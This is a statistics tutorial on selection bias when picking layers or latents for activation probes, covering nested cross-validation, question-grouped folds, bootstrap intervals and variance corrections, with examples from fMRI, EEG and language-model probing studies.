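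Neuroscientists argued publicly about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. For *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) asked researchers how they had obtained very high correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. Of the 53 articles with replies, 28 had selected voxels for correlating with the trait and then reported the correlation in the same data. Vul and colleagues also simulated pure noise for 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. The average activity of the voxels that passed a threshold of *p* < 0.01 correlated very strongly with a made-up trait.

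Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated but attributed most of the inflation to small samples combined with strict thresholds. Such a study can only report effects that it overestimates. The numbers above support both explanations. Reusing the selection data creates the bias, and the standard error determines its size.

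### Which data made the choice

Researchers usually divide their data into training rows, which set the weights, validation rows, which are used to make choices such as the layer, and test rows, which provide the reported score. Searching on the training or validation rows inflates the score used to pick the winner, but not the winner's score on separate test rows. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* states the reason as a lemma. Once the selection data have determined the winner, the test data are used to score a fixed candidate, so the error in its test score averages zero, just as it would for a candidate named in advance. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used cross-validated AUROC to choose among 32 layers, which inflates that AUROC but not the AUROCs on the evaluation sets.

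A team that chooses a layer on the training or validation rows can still pick a poor one. Its reported score will then be lower than it could have been, but it will still be an unbiased estimate for that layer. When data is scarce, researchers who don't want to give up rows for a separate validation set usually use nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice inside each training set.

Splitting the data does not remove the inflation if all of the data was used to choose the candidate. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using fMRI recordings of people who judged pictures of objects. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently to different conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier seemed to identify both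 the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same steps.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and, in the real recordings, for the task. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. Using the test data to select voxels had therefore created the apparent task effect and exaggerated the object effect. They also examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that reused its selection data. A team that ranks SAE latents on its full dataset, keeps the top 20 and only then splits off a test set makes the same mistake.

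### How much optimism researchers have measured

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of using test data to choose a layer. They studied six large networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. They fitted probes at successive internal stages of each network, with trained and with random weights, on three datasets, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, they compared the highest test score at any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on validation data. The stage chosen on validation data scored lower by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

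The difference changed the conclusion in 9 of the 36 combinations. In these, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the model's output when the researchers chose it on test data, but the stage chosen on validation data did worse than the output. For one model, a lead of 0.006 over the output became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 other combinations, the intermediate stage still beat the output when chosen on validation data.

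In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found much less inflation. They trained probes to predict facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from activations at 12 layers in each of 16 language models. They divided the roughly 800 examples for each task into three parts and chose the layer for each part using the other two. Choosing the best layer on all the data instead raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. These figures are approximate because the probes used to choose the layer for each part had been trained partly on that part.

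Most of the contrast between the two studies comes from a single EEG dataset. Averaging the results of Jeon and colleagues separately for each dataset gives the following comparison:

| Data | Examples scored | Average loss from not choosing on test data |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA, Alzheimer's disease (AUROC) | 159, from four people | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a, imagined movement (accuracy) | 1,152 | 0.016 |
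| Lee2019, imagined movement (AUROC) | 2,600 | 0.011 |
| Spelling tasks of Acharya and colleagues (accuracy) | about 800 per task | 0.001 to 0.019 |

The figures for the two larger EEG datasets are within the range of those for the spelling tasks. APAVA has few recordings, and those from one person resemble each other, so its test scores are very noisy. Its validation and test recordings also come from different people, so the best stage for one group may not be the best for the other. The figures of Jeon and colleagues include the test score lost by choosing the wrong stage, and they can never be negative, because no stage can score above the test maximum. They therefore tend to overstate selection optimism.

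The number of candidates explains little of the contrast, because the expected maximum grows slowly as candidates are added. Correlation between layers probably matters more. If twelve layers were equally good and had independent errors, the best would score on average 1.63 standard errors above their true accuracy. At 80% accuracy on 800 examples, one standard error is 0.014, so this inflation, or optimism, would be 0.023. The optimism was smaller than this on all the spelling tasks, as expected if neighbouring layers make similar mistakes.

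Other language-model studies report similarly modest effects. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010 AUROC when its method was rerun with nested cross-validation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which scores probes by a partial correlation, reports that scores at the best three layers differ by less than 0.015. For 9 of 12 models, the chosen layer did worse on test data than on validation data, as expected if selection inflates scores. However, if better and worse were equally likely, at least 9 of 12 would do worse about 7% of the time.

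An optimism of 0.01 is small for a probe that beats chance by 0.3, but it is two-thirds of the gain in the running example. The two figures are not fully comparable because these studies scored probes alone. A combined model also uses covariates that are the same at every layer, so its score should vary less between layers.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal that a question lacks necessary information, reports effects too large for a search over layers to explain. The weakest of its main results is an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 cases, about 7.2 standard errors above chance. The best of 49 layers with no signal would average about 2.2 standard errors above chance. Its strongest probes also scored between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embedding in all four models, so the choice of layer could not have produced the result. When testing probes on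 new subject areas, the study did pick the best layer after seeing the scores, and it treats those scores as optimistic upper bounds. This selection can only make it harder to support the study's claim that some probes transfer poorly.

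## Nested cross-validation: choosing inside the training data

Separate validation and test sets use up data quickly. With the running example's 500 questions, a team might train on 300, choose the layer on 100 and report the gain on the last 100. With only a fifth of the answers in the test set, the standard error of the gain would rise from 0.006 to about 0.013, and a gain of 0.015 would be little more than one standard error above zero. *Nested cross-validation* puts every question in a test fold once. An outer loop rotates the test fold, and an inner loop makes all the choices using only the remaining questions, so no question influences the choices behind its own score.

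*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* identifies nested cross-validation with a procedure that Stone had earlier called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". Other researchers call it double cross-validation. Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method, which computes confidence intervals.

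### The procedure for the running example

For the search over 128 combinations of layer and token position, the team would do the following:

1. Divide the 500 questions at random into five outer folds of 100, keeping the four answers to each question together. Set one fold aside as the test fold. The other 400 questions, with 1,600 answers, form the outer training set.
2. Divide the outer training set into five inner folds of 80 questions.
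3. Tune the baseline. Try several penalties and several sets of curved terms for length, confidence and difficulty, and keep the version with the best average score across the inner folds.
4. For each of the 128 candidates, train a probe on four inner folds and use it to score the fifth, rotating until every answer has a score from a probe that was not trained on its question. Add these scores to the tuned baseline as a new column, and measure the gain by cross-validation on the same inner folds.
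5. Pick the candidate with the largest inner gain. Break ties by a rule written down beforehand, such as taking the earlier layer.
6. Refit the baseline and the chosen probe on all 1,600 answers. Fit the combined model on the covariates and the probe scores from step 4.
7. Score the 400 answers in the test fold once with each model.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with each of the other four outer folds as the test fold.

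Every answer now has two predictions, one from a baseline and one from a combined model, and neither model had any contact with its question. If *f*ₒ and *g*ₒ are the two models for outer fold *o*, and *L* is the log loss on one answer, the nested gain is

(1/2000) Σₒ Σᵢ [*L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*ₒ(*x*ᵢ)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *g*ₒ(*x*ᵢ))],

where the inner sum runs over the answers in fold *o*. This is the paired version of the formula for a single model in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers. The inner gains from step 5 do not appear in it, because they contain selection optimism.

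AUROC needs slightly more care because it compares pairs of answers, and the five combined models may put their scores on different scales. Computing the AUROC gain within each test fold and averaging the five results avoids comparing a wrong answer from one fold with a right answer from another.

With five penalty strengths for each probe, the inner loop trains 5 × 5 × 128 × 5 = 16,000 probes, five times as many as an ordinary cross-validated sweep. The language model has to run over the answers only once, since the team can store and reuse the activations.

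### What has to happen inside the loop

Any step that uses the labels must run again within each outer training set. Other steps can run once on all the data, provided they don't adapt to the test rows.

| Step | Where it runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations, length and token confidence | Outside | Each answer's values depend on that answer alone |
| Computing latents with an SAE trained on other text | Outside | The SAE does not depend on the study's data |
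| Dropping latents that are zero on nearly every answer | Usually outside | The rule ignores the labels |
| Scaling activations to a common mean and variance | Inside | The mean and variance would otherwise include test rows |
| Ranking latents by how well they predict errors | Inside | The ranking uses the labels |
| Choosing the layer, the penalties and the curved terms | Inside | These choices use scores computed from labels |
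| Weighting the probe's score against the covariates | Inside | The weights depend on the labels |
| Setting a threshold for flagging an answer | Inside | A threshold tuned on test rows fits their noise |

Scaling on all the data usually does little harm, but scaling within the training folds takes almost no extra work. Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, predict people's cognitive scores from brain scans and fit everything on the training folds only, even the steps that compress the scans, which don't use the scores.

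The SAE is the hardest case. If the team trained its own SAE on the 2,000 answers, no labels leaked, but the latents may describe those texts better than they would describe new ones. The nested gain would then be a poor estimate of the gain on new questions. The team can train the SAE on unrelated text, or train a new one in each outer fold, which takes a lot of compute.

Covariates can also leak labels. Suppose the team measures a question's difficulty by how often the model got it wrong across the same four answers. That measure is computed from the labels the baseline is supposed to predict, so the baseline will look much too good and the gain from the activations much too small.

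### Simulations with and without the inner loop

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how far an ordinary cross-validated error can differ from the error on new samples when it is also used to choose the settings. Each of their simulated datasets had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features. In the null datasets the features were pure noise, so no classifier could achieve an error rate below 50% on new samples. For each of two classifiers, they chose the setting with the lowest cross-validated error, then compared that error with the error on 20,000 new samples.

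For a classifier that assigns each sample to the nearest class average, the tuned error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine, it averaged 41.7%. Both classifiers had an error of 50% on the new samples. The search for the first classifier varied only one setting, and even that can make noise look predictive when the sample is this small.

Varma and Simon then put the whole tuning procedure inside an outer loop that left out one sample at a time. On null data, the nested error estimate for the first classifier averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. On data in which ten features differed between the classes, the estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Nesting removed the downward bias from tuning but left a smaller upward bias.

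They attribute this pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That could explain the second result but not the first, because on null data a classifier has a 50% error rate however many samples it learns from. A likelier cause is that when two classes are equal in size, removing one sample puts its class in the minority and moves that class's average slightly away from it. This pushes the prediction towards the wrong class. Folds of 100 questions largely avoid this problem.

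Real datasets usually show smaller biases. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared tuning a classifier's two settings once on all the data with tuning them again inside every fold, using thirteen standard benchmarks. Tuning once gave a lower estimated error rate on all thirteen, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, and the difference exceeded twice its standard error on eleven. The largest difference was on a small breast-cancer dataset, where the estimated error rate was 26.3% with tuning once and 27.5% with tuning inside every fold. Many of these biases were as large as typical differences between competing classifiers.

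### The estimate describes a procedure

Suppose the nested gain in AUROC is 0.008 and the search picks layer 17 in three of the five outer folds. The 0.008 estimates the gain from searching 128 locations and keeping the best, with 400 questions to learn from. It doesn't estimate the gain from layer 17 alone, because the other two folds scored their test answers using other layers. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that a cross-validated error applies to the algorithm for building a model, which here includes the search, and not to any specific model.

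To get a model for use, the team runs steps 2 to 6 once more on all 500 questions. That run might pick layer 17 or another layer. The nested gain is still the right number to report for the resulting model, though it is probably slightly pessimistic because the final search uses a quarter more data than each earlier search.

The gain of a procedure can be much smaller than the gain of the best layer. In the earlier case, one location has a true gain of 0.010, the other 127 have none, and their errors are independent. Using 1,600 answers, the inner loop would choose the useful location about one time in six, so the nested gain would average a little under 0.002. If all 128 locations had a true gain of 0.005, the nested gain would average 0.005 whichever location it chose. A nested gain near zero may therefore mean that the activations add nothing, or that they add something at a location the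 search can't reliably find with this much data. Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias but does not make the study more sensitive, so a true average gain of 0.002 is still undetectable when the standard error is 0.006.

Widening the search can lower the nested gain. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with a single tunable scale for all inputs to a more flexible version with a separate scale for each input. The flexible version can imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. It did significantly better on only one of the thirteen benchmarks, and significantly worse on most, because the extra settings gave the tuning more ways to fit noise. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version improved the score used for tuning by 13%, yet its error rate on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. A team that adds token positions to its search runs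 the same risk.

### When the folds choose different layers

Inner loops often select different settings on different splits. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a 36-layer language model would solve a programming task from its activations at the last token of the prompt. The data were 444 tasks, each attempted once. Di Cicco drew 50 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. In each split, cross-validation within the training data was used to choose a penalty and a layer from the top eight. A separate sweep scored each layer by itself.

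| Layer | AUROC in the sweep (cross-validated within training data) | Times chosen, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.877 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.878 | 16 |
| 31 | 0.876 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.876 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.877 | 8 |
| 34 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 35 | 0.873 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.873 | 2 |

Every layer was selected at least twice, and the most frequently selected layer was chosen less than a third of the time. But the best and worst layers in the sweep differ by only 0.005 in AUROC, so the choice of layer hardly matters. The nested AUROC was 0.881, slightly above the sweep's best of 0.878. The models for the nested estimate were trained on 80% of the tasks and those for the sweep on 64%, which may have hidden any optimistic bias in the sweep's results.

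*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals from their structure, describes the same cancellation. Leaving out more data during selection raises the estimated error, and at some point this offsets the optimism from picking the best model. That point depends on the dataset, the method and the number of models tried, so a researcher can't rely on it as a correction. The paper adds that selection bias may be negligible when a search compares only a few stable models. A search over eight neighbouring layers of one network probably meets this condition, but a search over 16,384 latents does not.

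When folds select different candidates, the team should report the nested gain together with how often each candidate won and the inner scores of all candidates. If the inner scores are nearly flat across layers, as in Di Cicco's sweep, whether the gain is real doesn't depend on which layer was chosen, and the team only has to give up its claim about where the information sits. If the scores vary sharply between candidates and each fold picks a different peak, the search is mostly selecting on noise.

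Two folds may also pick different latents that are active on nearly the same answers, in which case the folds still largely agree. The team can check this by correlating the chosen latents' activations across all the answers. If the activations are unrelated, a claim about what the winning latent represents has little support, however convincing its top examples look.

Taking the layer selected most often and rerunning ordinary cross-validation with it in every fold reintroduces the bias, because the data in each test fold influenced which layer was selected in the other folds. Cawley and Talbot studied a popular protocol of this kind, which tunes a classifier on the first five of a hundred training sets and uses the median of the five settings for all hundred. Error rates fell on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks, by as much as one percentage point.

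They then repeated the comparison on simulated data with no overlap between training and test sets, and the protocol still gave lower error rates. A median of five noisy choices varies less than any one of them, so the protocol evaluates a better-informed search than anyone could run with a single dataset. A team can legitimately reduce this variation by averaging inside the loop, for example by combining the predictions of the ten best locations in each outer training set.

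### Ways the procedure goes wrong

The worst mistake is to split the folds by answer instead of by question. With five random folds of answers, about 99% of test answers have at least one other answer to the same question in the training set. At the last token of the question, the activation is identical for all four answers because the model has not started to write. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorize which labels came with that activation and repeat them for the test answer. Length, confidence and difficulty identify a question much less precisely, so the baseline gains less from the leak. The error therefore inflates both models' scores and the difference between them.

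Acharya and colleagues encountered this problem while developing their spelling probes. With a pool of about 100 words, a probe for the most frequent letter in a word was 100% accurate when copies of the same word could fall on both sides of the split. When they held out whole words, accuracy dropped to 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% from always guessing the most common answer. The 35.8% was misleading too, because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. With a pool of 6,000 words and the same grouping, accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 25.6% from guessing. They caution that the two set-ups also differed in other ways, so pool size may not explain the whole change.

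The right group may be larger than a single question. Marraffini and colleagues keep members of the same family in one fold because relatives resemble each other. Li and colleagues group by prompt in their main analysis of recalled identifiers. But different prompts can lead the model to produce the same identifier, and a classifier could learn which identifiers are fake, so they also test grouping by identifier and by blocks of vocabulary. In the running example, benchmark questions built from the same template would need to be in the same group.

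Grouping matters most in the outer loop. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of probes for the correctness of model outputs, groups its outer folds but not its inner ones. With ungrouped inner folds, the search may choose worse settings because they memorize, but the outer score still tests those choices on new groups. The study reports that its ordinary cross-validated AUROC was 0.005 higher than the nested one for one model and 0.026 lower for another, and concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. The comparison gives only limited support for that conclusion because the ordinary scores come from one fixed setting rather than the best one in a sweep, the inner loop as described chooses only how far to compress the activations and not the layer, and both differences are smaller than the spread between folds.

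Nested cross-validation also does not make a comparison fair. If the team searches 128 locations and five penalties for the larger model but leaves the baseline at its default settings, the procedure will estimate the difference between a tuned model and an untuned one. Cawley and Talbot give an example of uneven treatment producing a significant difference. When they tuned three classifiers inside every fold, they found little evidence that any was better than the others. When they switched one of the three to the median protocol and still tuned the other two inside every fold, it beat both at the 95% level.

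Di Cicco avoids this by tuning the baseline in the same folds as the probe. The baseline uses only prompt length, and replacing its logistic regression with a random forest, gradient boosting or a small neural network never raised its AUROC above 0.657. The baseline is still limited, because it does not include the tasks' difficulty tier (easy, medium or hard) as a covariate.

The outer folds stay independent of the selection only if the team looks at their results once. If it sees a nested gain of 0.004, changes how it averages over tokens, sees 0.007, changes the definition of a wrong answer and sees 0.013, it has used the outer folds to choose its method. The random seed for the folds can be selected in the same way. If the nested gain varies between random splits with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of ten seeds will be about 0.003 above the average.

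Averaging over several splits removes that temptation, and Li and colleagues average over three. But adding splits does not add data. Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 with a 95% interval of ±0.008, which describes the variation across 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty from having only 444 tasks is closer to ±0.03.

### Cheaper designs

With plenty of data, a single split into training, validation and test sets serves the same purpose and is simpler. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses published splits in which no person appears in more than one set, and chooses each probe's layer and penalty on the validation set.

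With only one split, noise affects the choice of settings as well as the score. In a simulation, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on different random validation sets of 64 cases, and the chosen settings ranged from far too simple to far too flexible. With 256 cases, the settings clustered much more closely around the best values. They also compared two other classifiers on 100 random splits of one benchmark. One had the lower test error on 64 splits and the other on 36, so a team with only one of those splits could easily have picked the worse classifier.

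*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses a layer by cross-validation on the training data, so it doesn't have to set aside training rows for validation or run an outer loop. Its evaluation sets come from different sources than the training data, so they also test whether a probe carries over to new material. But a poor score can then mean either that the probe is poor or that the chosen layer doesn't suit the new source. One of the evaluation sets for deception has only 54 examples, so the study adds a second with 742.

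The simplest design has no search. Li and colleagues set the layer in advance at 0.7 of the network's depth, which is about layer 20 of 28 in one model and 22 of 32 in the other. They also fixed the rule for which tokens to read, so they use the inner folds only to choose penalties. In the running example, the team would have one candidate instead of 128 and could test it on all 2,000 answers. The one-sided p-value of 0.006 would then need no correction for a search.

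The team must choose the depth without looking at its own labels, using either earlier papers or a pilot with different questions. Cawley and Talbot measured the bias that comes from choosing it in a "preliminary study" on the same data.

A depth borrowed from elsewhere may also be wrong. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), a study that detects Parkinson's disease from recorded speech, the selected layer of one large speech model was 24 on German recordings, 1 on Spanish and 22 on Czech. On a reading task, though, accuracy for the Spanish recordings was fairly stable across layers, so a fixed layer does not always do much worse than the selected one. When it does, the measured gain understates what the activations could offer. If the question is whether they add anything at all, understating the gain is a safer error than selection optimism.

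The team could also combine these designs by naming one layer and one token position in advance for its main test and reporting the nested search over all 128 locations as a secondary result. If the nested gain were clearly larger than the gain at the named location, the team would have a reason to name a different layer in its next study.

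## Bootstrap intervals for the gain

The team has to report how uncertain a gain of 0.015 is, whether it comes from one layer named in advance or from a nested search. Textbook standard errors for AUROC ignore that answers are grouped by question, so researchers often use the *bootstrap*. They draw many artificial datasets from the rows they have, recompute the gain on each, and treat the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

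### Resampling whole questions

In the running example, the team would do the following:

1. Save two predictions for each of the 2,000 answers, one from the baseline and one from the larger model. Neither model may have trained on that answer's question.
2. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement. About 316 different questions will appear, some of them several times, and about 184 will not appear at all. A question drawn twice contributes all four of its answers twice.
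3. Compute both AUROCs on the answers in this resample and subtract the baseline's from the larger model's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the differences and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

If the predictions come from five outer folds, the team resamples questions within each fold and, as before, averages the five differences.

Both AUROCs must come from the same resample to keep the comparison paired. If they came from two independent resamples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.015 instead of 0.006, by a standard approximation that ignores the grouping.

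Resampling single answers instead of questions makes the interval too narrow. The small invented example that shows why uses log loss, so the gain is a plain average and the bootstrap standard error can be worked out by hand. Each entry is the baseline's loss on one answer minus the larger model's.

| Question | Gains on its four answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.09 |
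| 2 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.02, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.03, −0.05, −0.01, −0.03 | −0.03 |

The average gain is 0.03. The standard deviation of the 20 entries is 0.045, so resampling answers gives a standard error of 0.045/√20 = 0.010 and a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.050. The standard deviation of the five question averages is 0.042, so resampling questions gives a standard error of 0.042/√5 = 0.019 and a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.067. The larger model looks clearly better only when answers are resampled, because the interval from resampling questions includes zero.

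The wider interval, from resampling questions, is the right one because a new study would have new questions. Question 5, where the larger model does worse, is missing from about 1% of resamples when answers are resampled, but from 33% when questions are. Resampling answers therefore understates how much the result depends on which five questions the team asked.

With *m* answers per question, resampling answers understates the standard error by a factor of about

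√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the gains on two answers to the same question. It is about 0.86 in the table. In the running example, a correlation of 0.42 would be enough to raise the standard error from 0.006 to 0.009.

The bootstrap should resample the same groups that the folds keep together, and there must be enough of them. With five questions, even the question-level standard error is about 11% too small on average, while with 500 the shortfall is negligible. Having few groups distorts the percentiles more than the standard error. The Alzheimer's test set that Jeon and colleagues used has recordings from four people, so a bootstrap over people can produce only 35 different combinations.

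### What fixed predictions leave out

None of the five steps refits a model, so the interval shows how much the gain would vary if the team tested the same two fitted models on other questions. This is the right interval for an existing detector tested on questions the team didn't use to build it.

A claim about activations in general involves more variation than that. The probe and the combined model would have learned different weights from other training questions. Another random division into folds might have led to different penalties, and the search might have selected another layer. The saved predictions reflect only one outcome of each step, so resampling them can't show what the other outcomes would have been.

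Leaving the search out of the bootstrap is the most serious omission, because it centres the interval on an inflated gain as well as making it too narrow. Suppose none of the 128 locations helps and their errors are independent. The 95% interval for the best location's gain would lie entirely above zero in about 96% of such studies (1 − 0.975¹²⁸). If the locations behaved like ten independent ones, this would still happen in 22% of studies. Drawing more resamples does not help, because they all vary around the same inflated gain.

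### Why cross-validated errors are dependent

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias, but its 500 question-level gains are still not independent. In Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, the dependence takes a simple form. Let *n* be the number of rows, here questions, and *K* the number of folds. The variance of the average score is

*a*₁/*n* + [(*n*/*K* − 1)/*n*] *a*₂ + [(*n* − *n*/*K*)/*n*] *a*₃,

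where *a*₁ is the variance of one question's score, *a*₂ the covariance between two questions in the same fold, and *a*₃ the covariance between two questions in different folds. Questions in the same fold share a fitted model, so a poor fit hurts both. Questions in different folds each helped to train the model that scored the other.

The usual standard error and a bootstrap of fixed predictions both include only the *a*₁ term. With 500 questions and five folds, the full variance is 0.002*a*₁ + 0.198*a*₂ + 0.8*a*₃. If the covariances *a*₂ and *a*₃ were each 0.2% of *a*₁, the variance would double and the true standard error would be 1.4 times the reported one. A correlation of 0.002 is too small to notice by looking at the scores. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of this variance can be computed from a single run of cross-validation.

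Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 rows and 1,000 features, of which four matter. They fitted a logistic regression with a fixed penalty that sets many weights to zero, and computed the usual 90% interval for its error rate. The interval should miss the true error 10% of the time, but it missed 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time. The ratio of rows to features in this example is far from that of a combined model with four columns and 1,600 training answers, but close to that of a probe fitted to thousands of coordinates from a few hundred examples.

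Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured the effect for AUROC. They train probes to detect demographic information, such as gender, in a model's activations, and they needed to know how far an AUROC could stray from 0.5 by chance. If *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, a fixed scoring rule that is unrelated to the labels has an AUROC with variance

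(*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1) / (12 *n*₊*n*₋).

With 150 cases of each kind, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.033. To test whether cross-validated scores follow this formula, Hai and Li replaced the activations with random numbers and ran their whole pipeline, usually 1,000 times per setting. The real standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value. A test at the 5% level that relied on the formula gave false positives in 7% to 11% of runs.

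They then widened the formula's standard deviation by a factor of 1.4, chosen to leave some margin above the largest inflation they had measured. False positives fell to between 2% and 4%. They chose this factor for their pipeline and for the AUROC of a probe on its own, so the gain over a baseline may need a larger or smaller one. If the same inflation of 1.17 to 1.31 applied to the running example, z would fall from 2.5 to between 1.9 and 2.1.

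Hai and Li also tested the common practice of repeating cross-validation with several random seeds and treating the results as independent. An earlier version of their analysis divided the standard deviation by √5 because it used five seeds. On random numbers, this method gave false positives in 22% to 32% of runs.

### Corrections for dependent folds

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction for repeated random splits. Suppose a researcher computes the gain on each of *J* splits and finds that these gains have variance *S*². The naive squared standard error, *S*²/*J*, shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds splits, even though the data stay the same. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with

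*S*² (1/*J* + *n*_test/*n*_train).

The added term depends on the relative sizes of the test and training sets and does not shrink with more splits. Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 came from 50 splits into 80% training and 20% test data. If it was calculated from a standard deviation divided by √50, the correction multiplies it by √(0.27/0.02), or about 3.7. The result is about ±0.03, consistent with the earlier estimate from the number of tasks.

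The added term is an educated guess that the results of two splits have a correlation equal to the share of the data in each test set, whatever the model. Bates and colleagues object that such corrections never address the covariances that cause the problem. In practice, the guess can work well. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) tried intervals from repeated splits on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with samples of 700 to 11,000 rows. The uncorrected interval contained the true error too rarely in every case, while the corrected one contained it close to the intended 95% of the time.

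Bayle and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions no correction is necessary. Let *h*ᵢ be the difference between two models' losses on row *i*, each fitted without that row's fold. If *h̄* is the average of these differences and σ̂² their variance, then

*h̄* ± 1.96 σ̂/√*n*

is a valid 95% interval in large samples. The theorem assumes independent rows, so in the running example a row has to be a question, with *h*ᵢ averaged over its four answers. It covers averages such as log loss but not AUROC, for which LeDell and colleagues had derived a similar result in 2015.

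This is essentially the formula whose intervals missed 31% of the time in the example with 90 rows. The two results are compatible partly because the intervals have different targets. Bayle and colleagues estimate the average true error of the *K* models that cross-validation trained, whereas Bates and colleagues estimate the error of the one model trained on all the data. The theorem also needs a large sample and a *stable* fitting procedure. Replacing one training row with a fresh one and refitting changes the loss on a given test row, and part of that change is common to all test rows. The procedure is stable if the average square of the remaining part becomes small compared with σ²/*n* as *n* grows, where σ² is the variance of *h*ᵢ.

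This condition is hard to meet when the gain is small. If the baseline and the larger model make nearly the same predictions, σ² is tiny, so even slight instability in the fit matters. (With a true gain of zero, this becomes the degeneracy that Williamson and colleagues found.) Bayle and colleagues saw the problem when they compared a weakly penalized neural network with a random forest of deep trees. Every test except the one with a single held-out set gave too many false positives. The intervals for each model's own error were still good, because those errors vary enough from row to row to make the refitting variation negligible. Pairing cancels the noise that both models share, so the refitting variation can then matter.

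A search is a likely source of instability because replacing one training question can change which location it selects. This hardly matters if the new location gives nearly the same predictions as the old one, as neighbouring layers often do, but a switch to an unrelated latent changes the losses on many test answers at once. Using strong penalties and fixing the candidate in advance bring a study closer to the theorem's conditions.

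Bates and colleagues take a different approach and measure the error of cross-validation directly. This is the other method that goes by the name of nested cross-validation. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, set out its steps, which for five folds are:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other four. Call the resulting estimate *A*.
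2. Train a model on all four folds and score it on the fold set aside. Call the average score *B*, and let *v* be the variance of the individual scores in that fold.
3. Compute (*A* − *B*)² − *v*/*r*, where *r* is the number of rows in the fold.
4. Repeat with each fold set aside and for many random divisions into folds, and average the results. The square root of the average is the standard error.

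*B* is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the trained model's true error. The squared difference between *A* and *B* therefore contains the squared error of the cross-validation estimate plus the noise in *B*, and subtracting *v*/*r* removes that noise. The argument also holds when each row's score is the difference between two models' losses, so a team can apply it to a log-loss gain. Bates and colleagues report coverage close to the intended level in many examples, including difficult ones where the usual interval missed two to three times as often as it should.

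The interval is for the error of the model trained on the data at hand, but cross-validation gives little information about that error. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues prove that, given the feature values, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validation instead estimates the average error of models trained on many such datasets. That average suits a claim about what activations add in general, but a team that wants to know how well one particular detector works would learn more by testing it on new questions.

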